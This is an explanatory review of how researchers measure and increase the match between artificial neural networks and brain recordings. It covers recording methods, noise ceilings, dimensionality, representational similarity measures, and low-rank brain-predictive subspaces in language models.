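# Neural networks aligned with brain activity: the geometry of their representations and the inductive biases it gives them

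## What does it mean to align a neural network with brain activity?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and passes on a single number, called its activity. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a sentence. The design is loosely based on the brain, where nerve cells, or neurons, also combine signals from many other cells. But ordinary training uses no information about brains, so a network may not process a photograph the way a visual cortex does.

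Researchers measure how closely a neural network matches a brain by presenting the same photographs or sentences to the network and to a person or a monkey, then comparing the activity. Over the past decade or so they have found a good deal of agreement, first in vision and later in language. Some have also used the brain recordings in training, to make the network's activity more like the brain's. They do this partly because a network that responds like visual cortex is a model of visual cortex that anyone can experiment on. They also hope to improve the networks. Brains learn from few examples and cope with clutter and noise, and a network that organises information in a similar way might gain some of the same abilities. Researchers are much less sure that this happens, or that the brain data is the cause, than they are that network and brain activity agree.

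### Representations as clouds of points

Suppose a layer has three units, and a photograph of a dog gives them activities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. A thousand photographs give a cloud of a thousand points, which is the layer's representation of the photographs. In *Relating Representational Geometry to Cortical Geometry in the Visual Cortex*, Acosta, Conwell and colleagues define the representation in a brain area the same way, with one axis for each recorded neuron or for each voxel, the small block of tissue that a brain scanner measures as one. Distances and angles work the same way in a space with a thousand axes as in a space with three.

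The layout of the cloud matters because it affects how easily later stages can use the information. If the points for dogs lie close together and far from the points for cars, a simple rule can separate the two groups. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) proposed describing both brains and models by the distances between their points, which avoids having to match units to neurons. The main alternative is to use regression to predict one system's activity from the other's.

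### What brain recordings capture and miss

A network's activity is fully open to inspection. A brain's is not, and each way of recording it gives a different partial view.

Recording spikes gives the closest view of brain activity. When a neuron fires, the voltage across its membrane jumps and falls back, and a fine electrode next to the cell registers a pulse that usually lasts less than two milliseconds (*Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*). The electrode has to go into the brain, so spike recordings from humans are rare and most of the data comes from animals. These recordings also sample few cells. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys, the highest stage of the pathway that recognises objects.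 Each site can pick up signals from several neighbouring cells at once.

Doctors implant electrodes in some people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses grids or strips on the surface of the brain, and stereo-electroencephalography (sEEG) uses thin probes that reach deep structures. Both record activity with millisecond resolution. Each contact pools the activity of many neurons, spread over several cubic millimetres according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, although microwires at the tip of a probe can record single cells. Researchers often use the part of the signal above about 70 Hz, which may track the spiking of nearby neurons. Doctors choose where to place the electrodes based on clinical need, so coverage differs between patients and never includes the whole brain.

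Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and can cover the whole brain. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. In the scans that Acosta and colleagues analysed, a voxel was 1.8 millimetres across, which is small for fMRI but still far larger than a neuron. Poor time resolution is a greater limitation, and faster scanners cannot fix it, because blood flow responds over seconds (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026, *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*). A listener hears several words while the response to the first is still building up.

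Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields just outside the head, both at millisecond resolution. Phillips and colleagues estimate that a signal large enough to show up on the scalp comes from millions of synapses, the junctions between neurons. Many different patterns of brain activity would produce the same readings, so locating the source takes extra assumptions. This is somewhat easier with MEG because skull and tissue distort magnetic fields less than electrical ones.

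A cloud of points from fMRI differs from the cloud that the neurons would give. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, state that comparing distances requires assuming that the measurement preserves the geometry of the neurons' activity. This assumption would hold well if the measured responses sampled the neurons' activity space at random. But a voxel averages over neighbouring cells instead of sampling at random, so any difference between stimuli that cancels out in the average is lost.

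### The noise ceiling

When a monkey sees the same photograph twice, the same neuron responds a little differently each time. A model that receives only the photograph cannot predict that difference. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variability.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Let S be the part of a neuron's response variance that depends on the photograph, and N the part that changes from one showing to the next. Averaging over k showings cuts the second part to N/k, provided the noise is independent each time, so a perfect model would explain this fraction of the variance:

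ceiling = S / (S + N/k)

If S and N are equal, the ceiling is 50 percent for a single showing and 75 percent for the average of three, the number of repeats in the fMRI data that Acosta and colleagues used. A model that explains 36 percent of the variance in the averaged data therefore explains 48 percent of the variance it could explain. Studies often report this second kind of figure as a share of the "explainable" variance.

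The correction makes scores from different recordings easier to compare, but a model that reaches the ceiling may still differ from the brain in ways the recordings can't reveal, especially if they are noisy. The ceiling is also an estimate, and researchers sometimes lack the recordings needed to make it. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte could estimate it for their human scans but not for their monkey data, which came from only two animals.

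### Subspaces, manifolds and dimensions

A cloud of points seldom fills its space evenly. With three units, if the third unit's activity always equals the sum of the first two, every point lies on a flat sheet, which is a subspace of the three-dimensional space. In a real network, "subspace" usually means a limited set of directions that carries some part of the activity. The points may also lie on something curved. If the inputs are photographs from a camera circling a cup, for example, the points may form a closed loop. A curved set that is smooth enough to look flat up close is called a manifold.

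To measure how a cloud of points spreads, one finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The variances along these directions, from largest to smallest, are the eigenspectrum, written λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, .... In many representations the n-th variance falls roughly as n to the power −α, where α is the spectral exponent. With α = 1 the tenth variance is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth. A larger exponent means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

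The effective dimension turns the whole eigenspectrum into a single count:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If a cloud has variances 8, 1 and 1, they sum to 10 and their squares sum to 66, so D is 10²/66, or about 1.5. A cloud with variances 4, 3 and 3 has the same total, but the squares sum to 34, so D is about 2.9. Both clouds extend in three directions, but the first is close to a line with some thickness and the second is nearly a ball. When d directions share the variance equally, D is exactly d.

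The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The loop of cup photographs needs one, the angle of the camera. Yet if the loop is a perfect circle, its variance is the same in two directions and its effective dimension is 2. Intrinsic dimension can be estimated from how the number of neighbours around a point grows with the radius. Doubling the radius roughly doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface.

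A representation can therefore be low-dimensional by one measure and high-dimensional by the other, so a claim about "dimension" means little unless it specifies the measure. The effective dimension also depends on the recordings. Noise that differs from neuron to neuron adds variance in every direction and tends to raise it, while a small set of stimuli limits it, because m points can vary in at most m − 1 directions.

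### Two senses of "aligned"

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines "representational alignment" as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. It distinguishes measuring that agreement from increasing it. To measure it, a researcher takes a network that has finished its ordinary training and tests how well it matches the brain, keeping its weights fixed. To increase it, the researcher makes the match an aim of training, so the weights change to improve it.

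If networks that recognise objects well also tend to match visual cortex, the match may help them, or both systems may have arrived at similar solutions to a similar problem. In the second case, forcing a closer match might achieve nothing. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite evidence against a simple link, including object-recognition models that perform better but agree less with human judgements. They also cite a U-shaped relation in learning from a few examples, where networks very close to human representations and networks very far from them both did better than those in between. Finding out what a closer match does requires changing the representation and measuring the effect. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) is a recent study that does this. It steers the geometry of vision networks during learning, then measures their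 match with visual cortex in both directions, predicting the brain from the network and the network from the brain.

In AI safety, an "aligned" system usually means one that acts in accordance with human values or intentions, which differs from both senses above. A recording of someone's brain activity as they look at photographs shows how their visual system sorts the photographs, but almost nothing about what they would approve of. Even a perfect copy of human language processing would not make a system honest, because people process language in the ordinary way when they lie.

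### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit its training data equally well. Suppose a child has seen only red apples and yellow bananas. "Red ones are apples" and "round ones are apples" both sort these fruits correctly, but the two rules give different answers for a green apple. If the child goes by shape, that preference came from something other than the examples, which fit both rules equally well.

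The same problem arises in networks on a larger scale, because a great many settings of the weights will fit the same training photographs. A network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure all influence which settings it ends up with. Among the networks that label the photographs correctly, brain data can add a bias towards those whose cloud of points resembles the one in visual cortex. This bias will help with new cases only to the extent that the brain's arrangement suits them.

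### From finding a match to training for one

Two studies from 2014 established the match between neural networks and brain activity in vision. Yamins and colleagues tested thousands of network designs on 5,760 images of objects against cluttered backgrounds. For each recording site in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's output units to the responses to some of the images, then tested its predictions on the rest. Designs that categorised objects better also predicted the neural responses better, with a correlation of 0.55 among designs drawn at random and 0.78 among designs optimised for categorising. The top layer of a larger network, built for performance and never fitted to neural data, predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model they compared.

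One batch in that study bears on the second sense of alignment. For this batch, the search selected 1,876 designs for how well they predicted IT. The best designs chosen for categorising predicted IT just as well as these did, but the designs chosen for predicting IT did not categorise as well as the first group. This is an early hint that selecting for a match with the brain does not by itself make a network more capable. The evidence is weak because the search varied only the design settings and drew the filter weights at random.

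Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte measured how far apart the same images were in 37 model representations, human fMRI data and monkey cell recordings, then compared those distances. A deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs came closest to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, though none of its layers reached the noise ceiling in the human data. A version did reach it after they recombined the network's features to sharpen divisions such as animate versus inanimate.

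In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) combined several neural and behavioural tests into one score and opened a public ranking of networks. Networks that did better on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, scored higher, but the link weakened once accuracy reached about 70 percent. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020), the group explained that modellers must commit in advance to which layer stands for which brain area and how large an image appears to the network, so that the model can fail. The ranking has since grown to include more than 200 vision models, as well as language models, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*

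Researchers moved gradually from scoring networks against brain data to training networks with it. McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016), in *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a student network to reproduce the distances between stimuli in a teacher, which was another artificial network. They proposed using a brain as the teacher in future work. Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2017), in *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, used fMRI from one adult who had viewed 1,386 photographs. They penalized a classifier more for mistakes on photographs whose category was clear from that person's visual cortex activity. Accuracy rose for all four categories tested (humans, animals, buildings and foods), and it rose more with simple hand-designed image features than with features from a trained network. The features stayed fixed, so the brain data changed the classifier's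 boundary between categories but not the representation of the images.

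## How is the geometric match between a brain and a network measured?

Comparing a layer of a network with a brain area starts with two tables of numbers. In the first, X, each row is a stimulus and each column is a unit. In the second, Y, the rows are the same stimuli in the same order, and the columns are neurons or voxels. The columns of the two tables do not correspond, since unit 12 has no particular link to voxel 12, and the tables rarely have the same number of columns. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that two networks that differ only in the order of their units should count as identical, yet subtracting one table from the other would usually leave a large difference.

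Every measure therefore has to ignore some changes to a representation, and reordering the units is clearly one of them. It is less clear whether a measure should also ignore a rotation of the whole cloud of points or a stretch along one direction, and the common measures differ on this.

Four stimuli can illustrate how the measures differ: a large red disc, a large blue disc, a small red disc and a small blue disc. System A has two units. One responds +1 to large discs and −1 to small ones, and the other responds +1 to red and −1 to blue. The two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the responses to the four discs, plotted as points, form a square. System B is a copy of A whose colour unit responds a tenth as strongly, which turns the square into a long, thin rectangle. B still distinguishes all four discs, but whether it matches A depends on the measure.

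### Predicting one system from the other

Encoding models are the usual choice for comparing networks with brains. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), for instance, uses an encoding score as its main result and adds two of the geometric measures below only as checks. The model predicts the responses y of one neuron or voxel as a weighted sum of the units, with the weights w that minimise

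(1/m) ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where m is the number of stimuli. The first term is the average squared error. The second is the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Without it, a layer with thousands of units could fit a few hundred responses perfectly, noise included. If every column has a mean of zero, the best weights are w = (C + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/m, where C is the covariance matrix of the units and I is the identity matrix.

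Like Yamins and colleagues, *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) fits the weights on some images and tests them on others. It also uses the training images to choose which network layer to compare with each brain area, picking the layer with the best average score across the people scanned.

With no noise and no penalty, A and B predict each other perfectly. Recovering A's colour unit from B only takes a weight of 10. The same holds for any invertible linear map of the network's activity, meaning any mixing and stretching of the units that a second linear map could undo, because the regression weights can include that second map. So a perfect score shows that the network carries the information in linear form, but it doesn't measure how strongly the network represents it.

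A ridge penalty changes this because it heavily penalises a weight of 10. With λ = 0.01, the predicted colour signal has half its true amplitude and the model explains 75 percent of its variance, while the prediction of size remains almost perfect. Ridge regression thus favours features that the network represents with large variance. Noise in the weaker unit would have a similar effect.

Regression scores also depend on which system is used to predict the other, as Williams and colleagues note. A network that contained everything in a brain area plus a thousand unrelated features could still predict the area perfectly. Only reverse predictivity, which uses the brain to predict the network, would reveal the extra features.

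### Comparing distances and similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used in 2014, compares the distances between stimuli in two systems. With m stimuli, each system has a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and the score is the correlation between the two lists. The four discs have six distances. In A, the four sides of the square have length 2 and the two diagonals 2.83. In B, two sides shrink to 0.2 and the diagonals to 2.01, so the correlation between the lists is 0.50.

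Many researchers use a rank correlation instead, which depends only on the order of the distances. That raises the score for A and B to 0.87. This choice may matter much less in larger datasets. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) made the same switch on fMRI data, and the brain areas' new scores had a 0.99 correlation with the old ones.

Rotating or shifting a cloud of points leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged, and correlating the lists of distances removes the effect of uniform scaling. RSA is therefore insensitive to all three changes but sensitive to a stretch along one direction. This holds exactly only for straight-line distances. Another popular distance is one minus the correlation between two activity patterns. Computing it subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and both a rotation and a shift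 can change the result.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares how the two systems relate the stimuli to one another, but with similarities (dot products) instead of distances. Once every column has a mean of zero, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and like RSA it ignores rotation, shifts and uniform scaling. When the two systems vary along matching directions, with variances λᵢ in one and μᵢ in the other, the formula reduces to

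CKA = Σ λᵢμᵢ / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μᵢ²)

A has variances of 1 and 1, and B has variances of 1 and 0.01, so their CKA is 1.01 / √(2 × 1.0001), or about 0.714. If B lost its colour unit altogether, the score would only fall to 0.707. CKA weights each direction by its variance, so a weak feature and a missing one give nearly the same score.

RSA and CKA are closely related. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that, once scale and redundant features are removed, they agree for systems that match almost perfectly but can disagree for others. The fMRI study that tried both kinds of correlation also tried CKA and found the same three hubs of shared activity, but the lateral occipitotemporal cortex (part of the side of the visual cortex) scored higher relative to early visual cortex with CKA than with RSA.

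### Rotating and stretching one cloud to fit the other

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of units and a weighted sum of neurons whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This gives correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, and the usual score is their average or the average of their squares. For A and B, both correlations are 1. Applying an invertible linear map to either system doesn't change the correlations, so CCA detects shared content at any strength.

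That flexibility is a problem when stimuli are scarce. If each system has at least m − 1 linearly independent columns, CCA finds perfect correlations even between two tables of random numbers. Brain scans with thousands of voxels and a few hundred images easily meet this condition. One variant, SVCCA, first keeps only the strongest directions of each system, enough to explain 99 percent of the variance. Another, PWCCA, gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the activity.

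Procrustes distance, from the statistics of shapes, allows only rigid movements. The steps are to centre both clouds, add columns of zeros to the smaller table if the sizes differ, find the rotation or reflection Q that best lays one cloud over the other, and measure what is left:

d = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

A standard matrix decomposition gives the best Q directly. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) rewrites the distance in terms of covariances, which makes the columns of zeros unnecessary. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains that d depends on the overall size of the two clouds, but the angle between them after the best rotation does not. For A and B, the cosine of that angle is 1.1 / √(2 × 1.01), or about 0.77, so the angle is 39 degrees. Removing B's colour unit would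 widen it to 45 degrees. The angle is more sensitive to this change than CKA is because it weights each direction by its standard deviation, while CKA uses the variance.

Williams and colleagues treat Procrustes distance as one member of a family of distances. Allowing only reorderings of the units gives a stricter distance. Equalising the variance in all directions before rotating gives a distance closely related to CCA, and partly equalising it gives distances between that one and Procrustes. All of these are distances in the mathematical sense, so if one network is close to two others, those two cannot be far from each other. Clustering methods often rely on this property, which the usual RSA, CKA and CCA scores do not guarantee. The values depend on the number of stimuli. In one of their tests on artificial networks, a rotation-invariant distance was still rising at 10,000 images, so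 distances from studies with different numbers of images are hard to compare.

### Do individual units matter?

Rotation doesn't affect any of these measures. Suppose system C replaces A's two units with one that responds to size plus colour and one that responds to size minus colour, each divided by √2. This turns the square by 45 degrees. Regression, RSA, CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance all give a perfect match between A and C, even though no unit in C codes size or colour alone.

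Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that does register it. They compute the correlation rᵢⱼ between each unit i of one system and each unit j of the other, then pair the units up to maximise

s = Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here P is a table of matching weights in which every unit of a system has the same total weight. If the systems have different numbers of units, a unit can split its weight among several partners. A and C score 0.71 because each mixture correlates at 0.71 with its partner. A and B score 1.00 because correlation doesn't depend on how strongly a unit responds. Soft matching therefore penalises mixing units, which CKA ignores, but not changing how strongly individual units respond, which CKA penalises.

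| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, no penalty | no effect | no effect | no effect | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression | no effect | can change the score | can change the score | 0.87 (λ = 0.01) |
| RSA, straight-line distances | no effect | no effect | can change the score | 0.50, or 0.87 by rank |
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | can change the score | 0.71 |
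| CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, cosine of the angle | no effect | no effect | can change the score | 0.77 |
| Soft matching correlation | can change the score | no effect | can change the score | 1.00 |

For the two regressions, the changes in the table are to the predicting system, and the ridge score measures how well B predicts A.

Privileged axes are directions that single neurons or units line up with more than chance would explain. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that brains have them. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. Axis-based scores also separated models that standard scores rated about equally. The paper is a conference abstract without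 effect sizes, so the strength of the consistency is hard to judge. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests one explanation, that the nonlinear step inside each unit makes some directions more useful than others for the task.

The question is even harder to answer with fMRI, because each voxel averages over many neurons. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) addresses this by splitting the voxel responses into a few non-negative components. It records how often each pair of images has the same dominant component, then correlates these records between systems. This measure resembles RSA but remains sensitive to the axes.

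### Which measures tell systems apart best?

One way to judge the measures is to test them on systems whose grouping is already known. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) sorted 35 vision networks, all trained on ImageNet photographs, into families by architecture and by whether training had used labels. For each measure, they compared the average similarity between networks in the same family with the average between networks in different families. Their index d′ is the difference between these two averages, divided by the typical spread of the similarities.

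RSA had the highest d′ at 3.95, followed by linear CKA at 3.91, soft matching at 3.59, Procrustes at 2.96 and linear regression at 2.09. The two CCA variants had the lowest, with PWCCA at 1.55 and SVCCA at 1.02. Among the measures that fit one system to the other, separation fell steadily as the fit became more flexible.

Brain data gave a similar pattern. Using fMRI from four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs, Wu and colleagues tested whether the same visual area in two people scored as more alike than different areas did. RSA, CKA and soft matching again did better than the more flexible fits. They left CCA out of this test because the large number of voxels had inflated its scores. They also merged the measures into one network of similarities, which separated the groups far better than any single measure, with a d′ of 12.42 for the neural networks and 21.45 for the brain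 areas. The merged score sorts systems into groups well but does not show which property sets them apart.

These results show which measures are sensitive to differences between families, but a more sensitive measure is not necessarily more correct. *Measuring the Measures* (2025), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that the test relies on a human intuition that families should differ. Networks from different families may carry much the same linearly readable information, in which case regression's low d′ would be accurate.

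Acosta and colleagues instead tested how well each measure's distances between 11 visual areas fitted the physical distances along the cortical surface, assuming that neighbouring patches of cortex represent similar things. The fit varied least from person to person for the shape distances. This is weak evidence for preferring shape distances, because the study included only four people and the researchers call their own test coarse.

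### What a score implies about decodable information

Later stages can use only what they can read out of a brain area or layer. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) works out what the similarity scores imply about this readable information. One can fit the best linear readout from each system of any quantity that varies across the stimuli, such as the size of the discs, then measure how well the two readouts' outputs agree, averaging over random choices of the quantity.

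They proved that linear CKA and the average squared correlation from CCA both equal this average agreement, scaled to a maximum of 1, and differ only in how the readouts are penalized. The penalty is on large weights for linear CKA and on strong output for CCA.

This explains the scores for A and B. A readout of colour from B would need a large weight, so under CKA's penalty the colour signal stays faint and agrees poorly with the one from A. Under CCA's penalty, the readout can amplify colour without a larger penalty. A CKA of 0.71 therefore doesn't mean that 29 percent of the information is missing. A high CKA also doesn't guarantee that two systems carry the same information. CKA between B and a system that has only the size unit is above 0.9999, although colour can't be decoded from the second system at all.

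Procrustes distance gives a firmer guarantee. Harvey and colleagues proved that if it is small, the two systems' readouts must be close on average. A large distance does not always mean that the readouts differ much, because it can come from small differences in many directions. Suppose both systems are scaled to the same total variance and their squared Procrustes distance is 1, half the maximum. The average squared gap between their readouts is between 0.5 and 1.5 if the difference between their tables of stimulus similarities has an effective dimension of 2, but only between 0.02 and 0.06 if the effective dimension is 50.

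The proofs cover linear readouts and give equal weight to all possible targets, including ones no animal would need. A brain area may serve only a few targets, and the agreement on those could be much better or worse than the average. Harvey and colleagues also cite work in which recurrent networks with different architectures solved a task with similar dynamics but different geometry, so a mismatch in geometry does not necessarily mean a different method.

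### What the newer measures add

Topological RSA assumes that some distances between stimuli are more informative than others. Very small distances may be mostly noise, and two stimuli that are already easy to tell apart do not become more distinct by moving further away. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, therefore replace every distance below a lower threshold l with 0 and every distance above an upper threshold u with 1, and rescale each distance d in between as (d − l)/(u − l). When the thresholds are close together, the result mostly shows which stimuli are neighbours.

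A cloud of points shaped like a figure 8 shows the difference. The shape has two holes if the strokes touch at the crossing, but only one if one stroke passes just above the other. The distances between points are nearly the same in both cases, but the points at the crossing have different neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte used fMRI data from 24 people who had seen 62 images, and tried to identify eight brain regions in one person from the data of the others. Settings that emphasised neighbours did about as well as those that kept most of the geometry (p = 0.43). The method did not beat ordinary RSA, but the results showed that roughly the smallest and largest thirds of the distances were unnecessary for telling the regions apart.

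Recovery profiles address a weakness of encoding scores, which average over everything in the brain's response. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used fMRI from eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times. They split the repeats in half and predicted one half from the other using reduced-rank regression, which restricts the prediction to a few directions. They repeated this over many random splits and used the directions that kept reappearing as the reference for each brain area. For any network, they then calculated how much of each reference direction lies within the subspace spanned by the network's predictions, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

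In early and intermediate visual areas, three directions held 88.6 percent of the reference's weight on average. Other people's brains recovered 96 percent of the leading direction and 87 percent of the top ten, which sets a human standard for networks. Trained networks were also compared with untrained ones of the same design, which had random weights. In 29 such pairs, the encoding scores were within 0.01 of each other. Yet in 21 of them the trained network recovered more of the reference, by a margin larger than 90 percent of the differences between equally accurate human brains. Encoding scores alone would not have revealed this difference. The method needs repeated recordings, and Nakamura and colleagues do not try to say what the individual directions represent.

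Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, asks whether a brain and a network change in corresponding ways when the stimulus changes, for example from a picture of a tool to a picture of an animal. A linear map translates the brain's change into the network's activity space, where it is compared with the network's own change. The score is the gap between the two, averaged over both directions of translation and divided by the gap for shuffled pairs, so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is chance.

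In a simulation with five features, one network kept only position (two features) and another kept only size, angle and colour. The top CCA correlation was 0.99 for both. The RSA scores differed, at 0.57 and 0.72, but didn't show which features each network had lost. The new score did, because it was about 0.02 for the features a network had kept and about 0.57 for those it had lost.

On fMRI from five people and three vision networks, the change between animate and inanimate things had the best (lowest) score, 0.39, and the next feature scored 0.52. These scores are weaker evidence of a match than their distance from 1 suggests, because a network with no relevant structure still scored about 0.57 in the simulation. This comparison is rough, since the simulation is much simpler than real data. The results also depend on another artificial network, which defines what counts as a change in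 animacy.

### Choosing a measure

It usually helps to report an encoding score together with a geometric one. For A and B, perfect regression and a CKA of 0.71 together suggest that the systems share their content and differ in how strongly they represent it, which neither number could show alone. Beyond that, the choice depends on the question:

- Can a weighted sum of the network's units predict this brain area? Use an encoding model, tested on new stimuli and compared with the noise ceiling.
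- Do the two systems treat the same stimuli as similar? Use RSA, with a rank correlation if only the order of the distances should count, or topological RSA if only neighbours should.
- Do their strongest patterns of variation agree? Use linear CKA.
- Do the clouds have the same shape, weaker directions included? Use Procrustes distance, which also suits clustering many systems.
- Do they share any linear content, however faint? Use CCA, but only with many more stimuli than units or voxels.
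- Do single units and neurons respond alike? Use soft matching, preferably on recordings from single cells.
- Which parts of the brain's response does the network capture? Use a recovery profile, or Kamitani's score if the question is about a particular feature such as animacy.

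## How much of a network's representation does the brain share?

An encoding score measures how much of the brain's response a network predicts, but not how much of the network's activity has a counterpart in the brain.

Suppose a network has three units that code the uncorrelated features a, b and c, and a brain area has two neurons that code a and b. The units predict both neurons perfectly, so forward predictivity is 1. The neurons predict the units for a and b perfectly but cannot predict the unit for c, so reverse predictivity, averaged over the three units, is 2/3.

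Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and a single unit often mixes several features, so researchers can't simply list the features that the brain shares. Instead, they look for directions in the network's activity that predict brain activity, or they reverse the regression and predict the network's activity from the brain's.

### Finding the directions that predict the brain

Reduced-rank regression is an encoding model that may use only a limited number of directions in the network's activity. That number is the rank, k. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A low-rank space captures linear alignment between LLM and human neural activity*, carry it out as follows:

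1. Fit a ridge encoding model to all the recording sites at once. The weights form a table W, with one row for each unit and one column for each site, and the predicted responses are Ŷ = XW.
2. Find the patterns across sites that account for most of the variation in Ŷ. A standard matrix decomposition gives them in order of strength, and the first k become the columns of a table V.
3. Compute A = WV. Each column of A is a weighted sum of the network's units, and it gives the direction in the network's activity that drives one of the k patterns.
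4. Replace the columns of A with perpendicular ones of equal length that span the same directions, so that no direction counts for more just because its weights are large.
5. Describe each stimulus by its k coordinates along these directions, fit a new ridge model from those k numbers to the brain responses, and test it on data left out of the fit.

Repeating this for increasing k gives a curve that rises and then levels off. The rank where it levels off is an estimate of the size of the brain-predictive subspace.

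Principal component analysis (PCA), by comparison, ignores the brain data and keeps the k directions along which the network's activity varies most. In the example above, suppose c has a variance of 100 while a and b each have a variance of 1. PCA keeps c first, which predicts neither neuron, so it needs all three directions to predict both neurons, whereas reduced-rank regression needs two. A large gap between the methods therefore means that the directions along which the network's activity varies most are not the ones that predict the brain.

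### Tens of directions in language models

Paris and Finn applied the method to three sets of recordings from people hearing natural speech. The Podcast set has ECoG from 1,330 electrodes in nine people who listened to a 30-minute story. The Cars 2 set has sEEG from three people who heard about 8,000 words while watching that film. The last set has fMRI from eight people who listened to stories over five sessions.

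They compared these with five trained language models. GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 learned to predict the next word, and RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words. The two controls were a GPT-2 with random weights and GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same 300 numbers in every context. They took each network's activity for every word at five depths, from the first layer to the last.

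Each curve was taken to level off at the smallest rank where prediction reached 99 percent of its peak, and this had to hold for poorly predicted sites as well as well-predicted ones. Between 1 and 3 percent of a layer's dimensions were enough. On the Podcast data the average was 20 directions, while PCA generally needed hundreds. The reduced models often predicted new responses better than the full ridge model, probably because the discarded directions had mostly added noise to the fit.

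The exact rank depends on how one treats the worst sites. Paris and Finn tracked five percentiles of performance across sites and ignored any whose correlation never rose above 0.005. Without that rule, the rank for some layers went up by about 1,000. But the gap between reduced-rank regression and PCA remained at every threshold they tried.

The GPT-2 with random weights shows how much prediction is possible without any learning. For each layer, Paris and Finn counted the sites that it predicted better than chance:

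| Recordings | Untrained GPT-2, first layer | Untrained GPT-2, last layer | Trained GPT-2, first layer | Trained GPT-2, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast (electrodes) | 350 | 90 | 275 | 541 |
| Cars 2 (electrodes) | 107 | 51 | 103 | 225 |
| fMRI (voxels) | 144,979 | 284,196 | 296,089 | 317,423 |

In the electrode data, the count rises with depth in the trained network and falls in the untrained one, so training matters. In the fMRI data, the last layer of the untrained network predicts about 90 percent as many voxels as the last layer of the trained one. A network can therefore predict a voxel above chance without having learned any language, though the counts don't show how accurate the predictions are. Even with random weights, a network produces a different pattern of activity for each word, and a regression can use anything correlated with particular words, such as their length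 or frequency.

Paris and Finn found that 1 to 3 percent of the dimensions sufficed for six networks, including the untrained one. A low rank therefore does not by itself show that a network and a brain process language alike.

### Do the same directions work for other people and other recordings?

To test whether the directions are specific to one person, Paris and Finn left out one person at a time and found the directions from everyone else's recordings. They then refitted only the final step, from the directions to the responses, for the person left out. Tens of directions again gave nearly the full score. For the Podcast and fMRI data, the score levelled off at about the same rank whether or not that person's data had been used to find the directions. The difference was larger for Cars 2, which has only three people. Because the people in each set heard largely the same material, some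 of the agreement may come from the stories rather than from the listeners.

Transferring the directions from one dataset to another avoids that problem, but the results were weaker. Transferred directions reached their full score more slowly than directions found in the dataset itself, though faster than transferred PCA directions in all six pairings. PCA uses no brain data, yet its directions also transferred poorly, and the losses for the two methods were correlated (r = 0.58), so some of the loss comes from differences between the stories.

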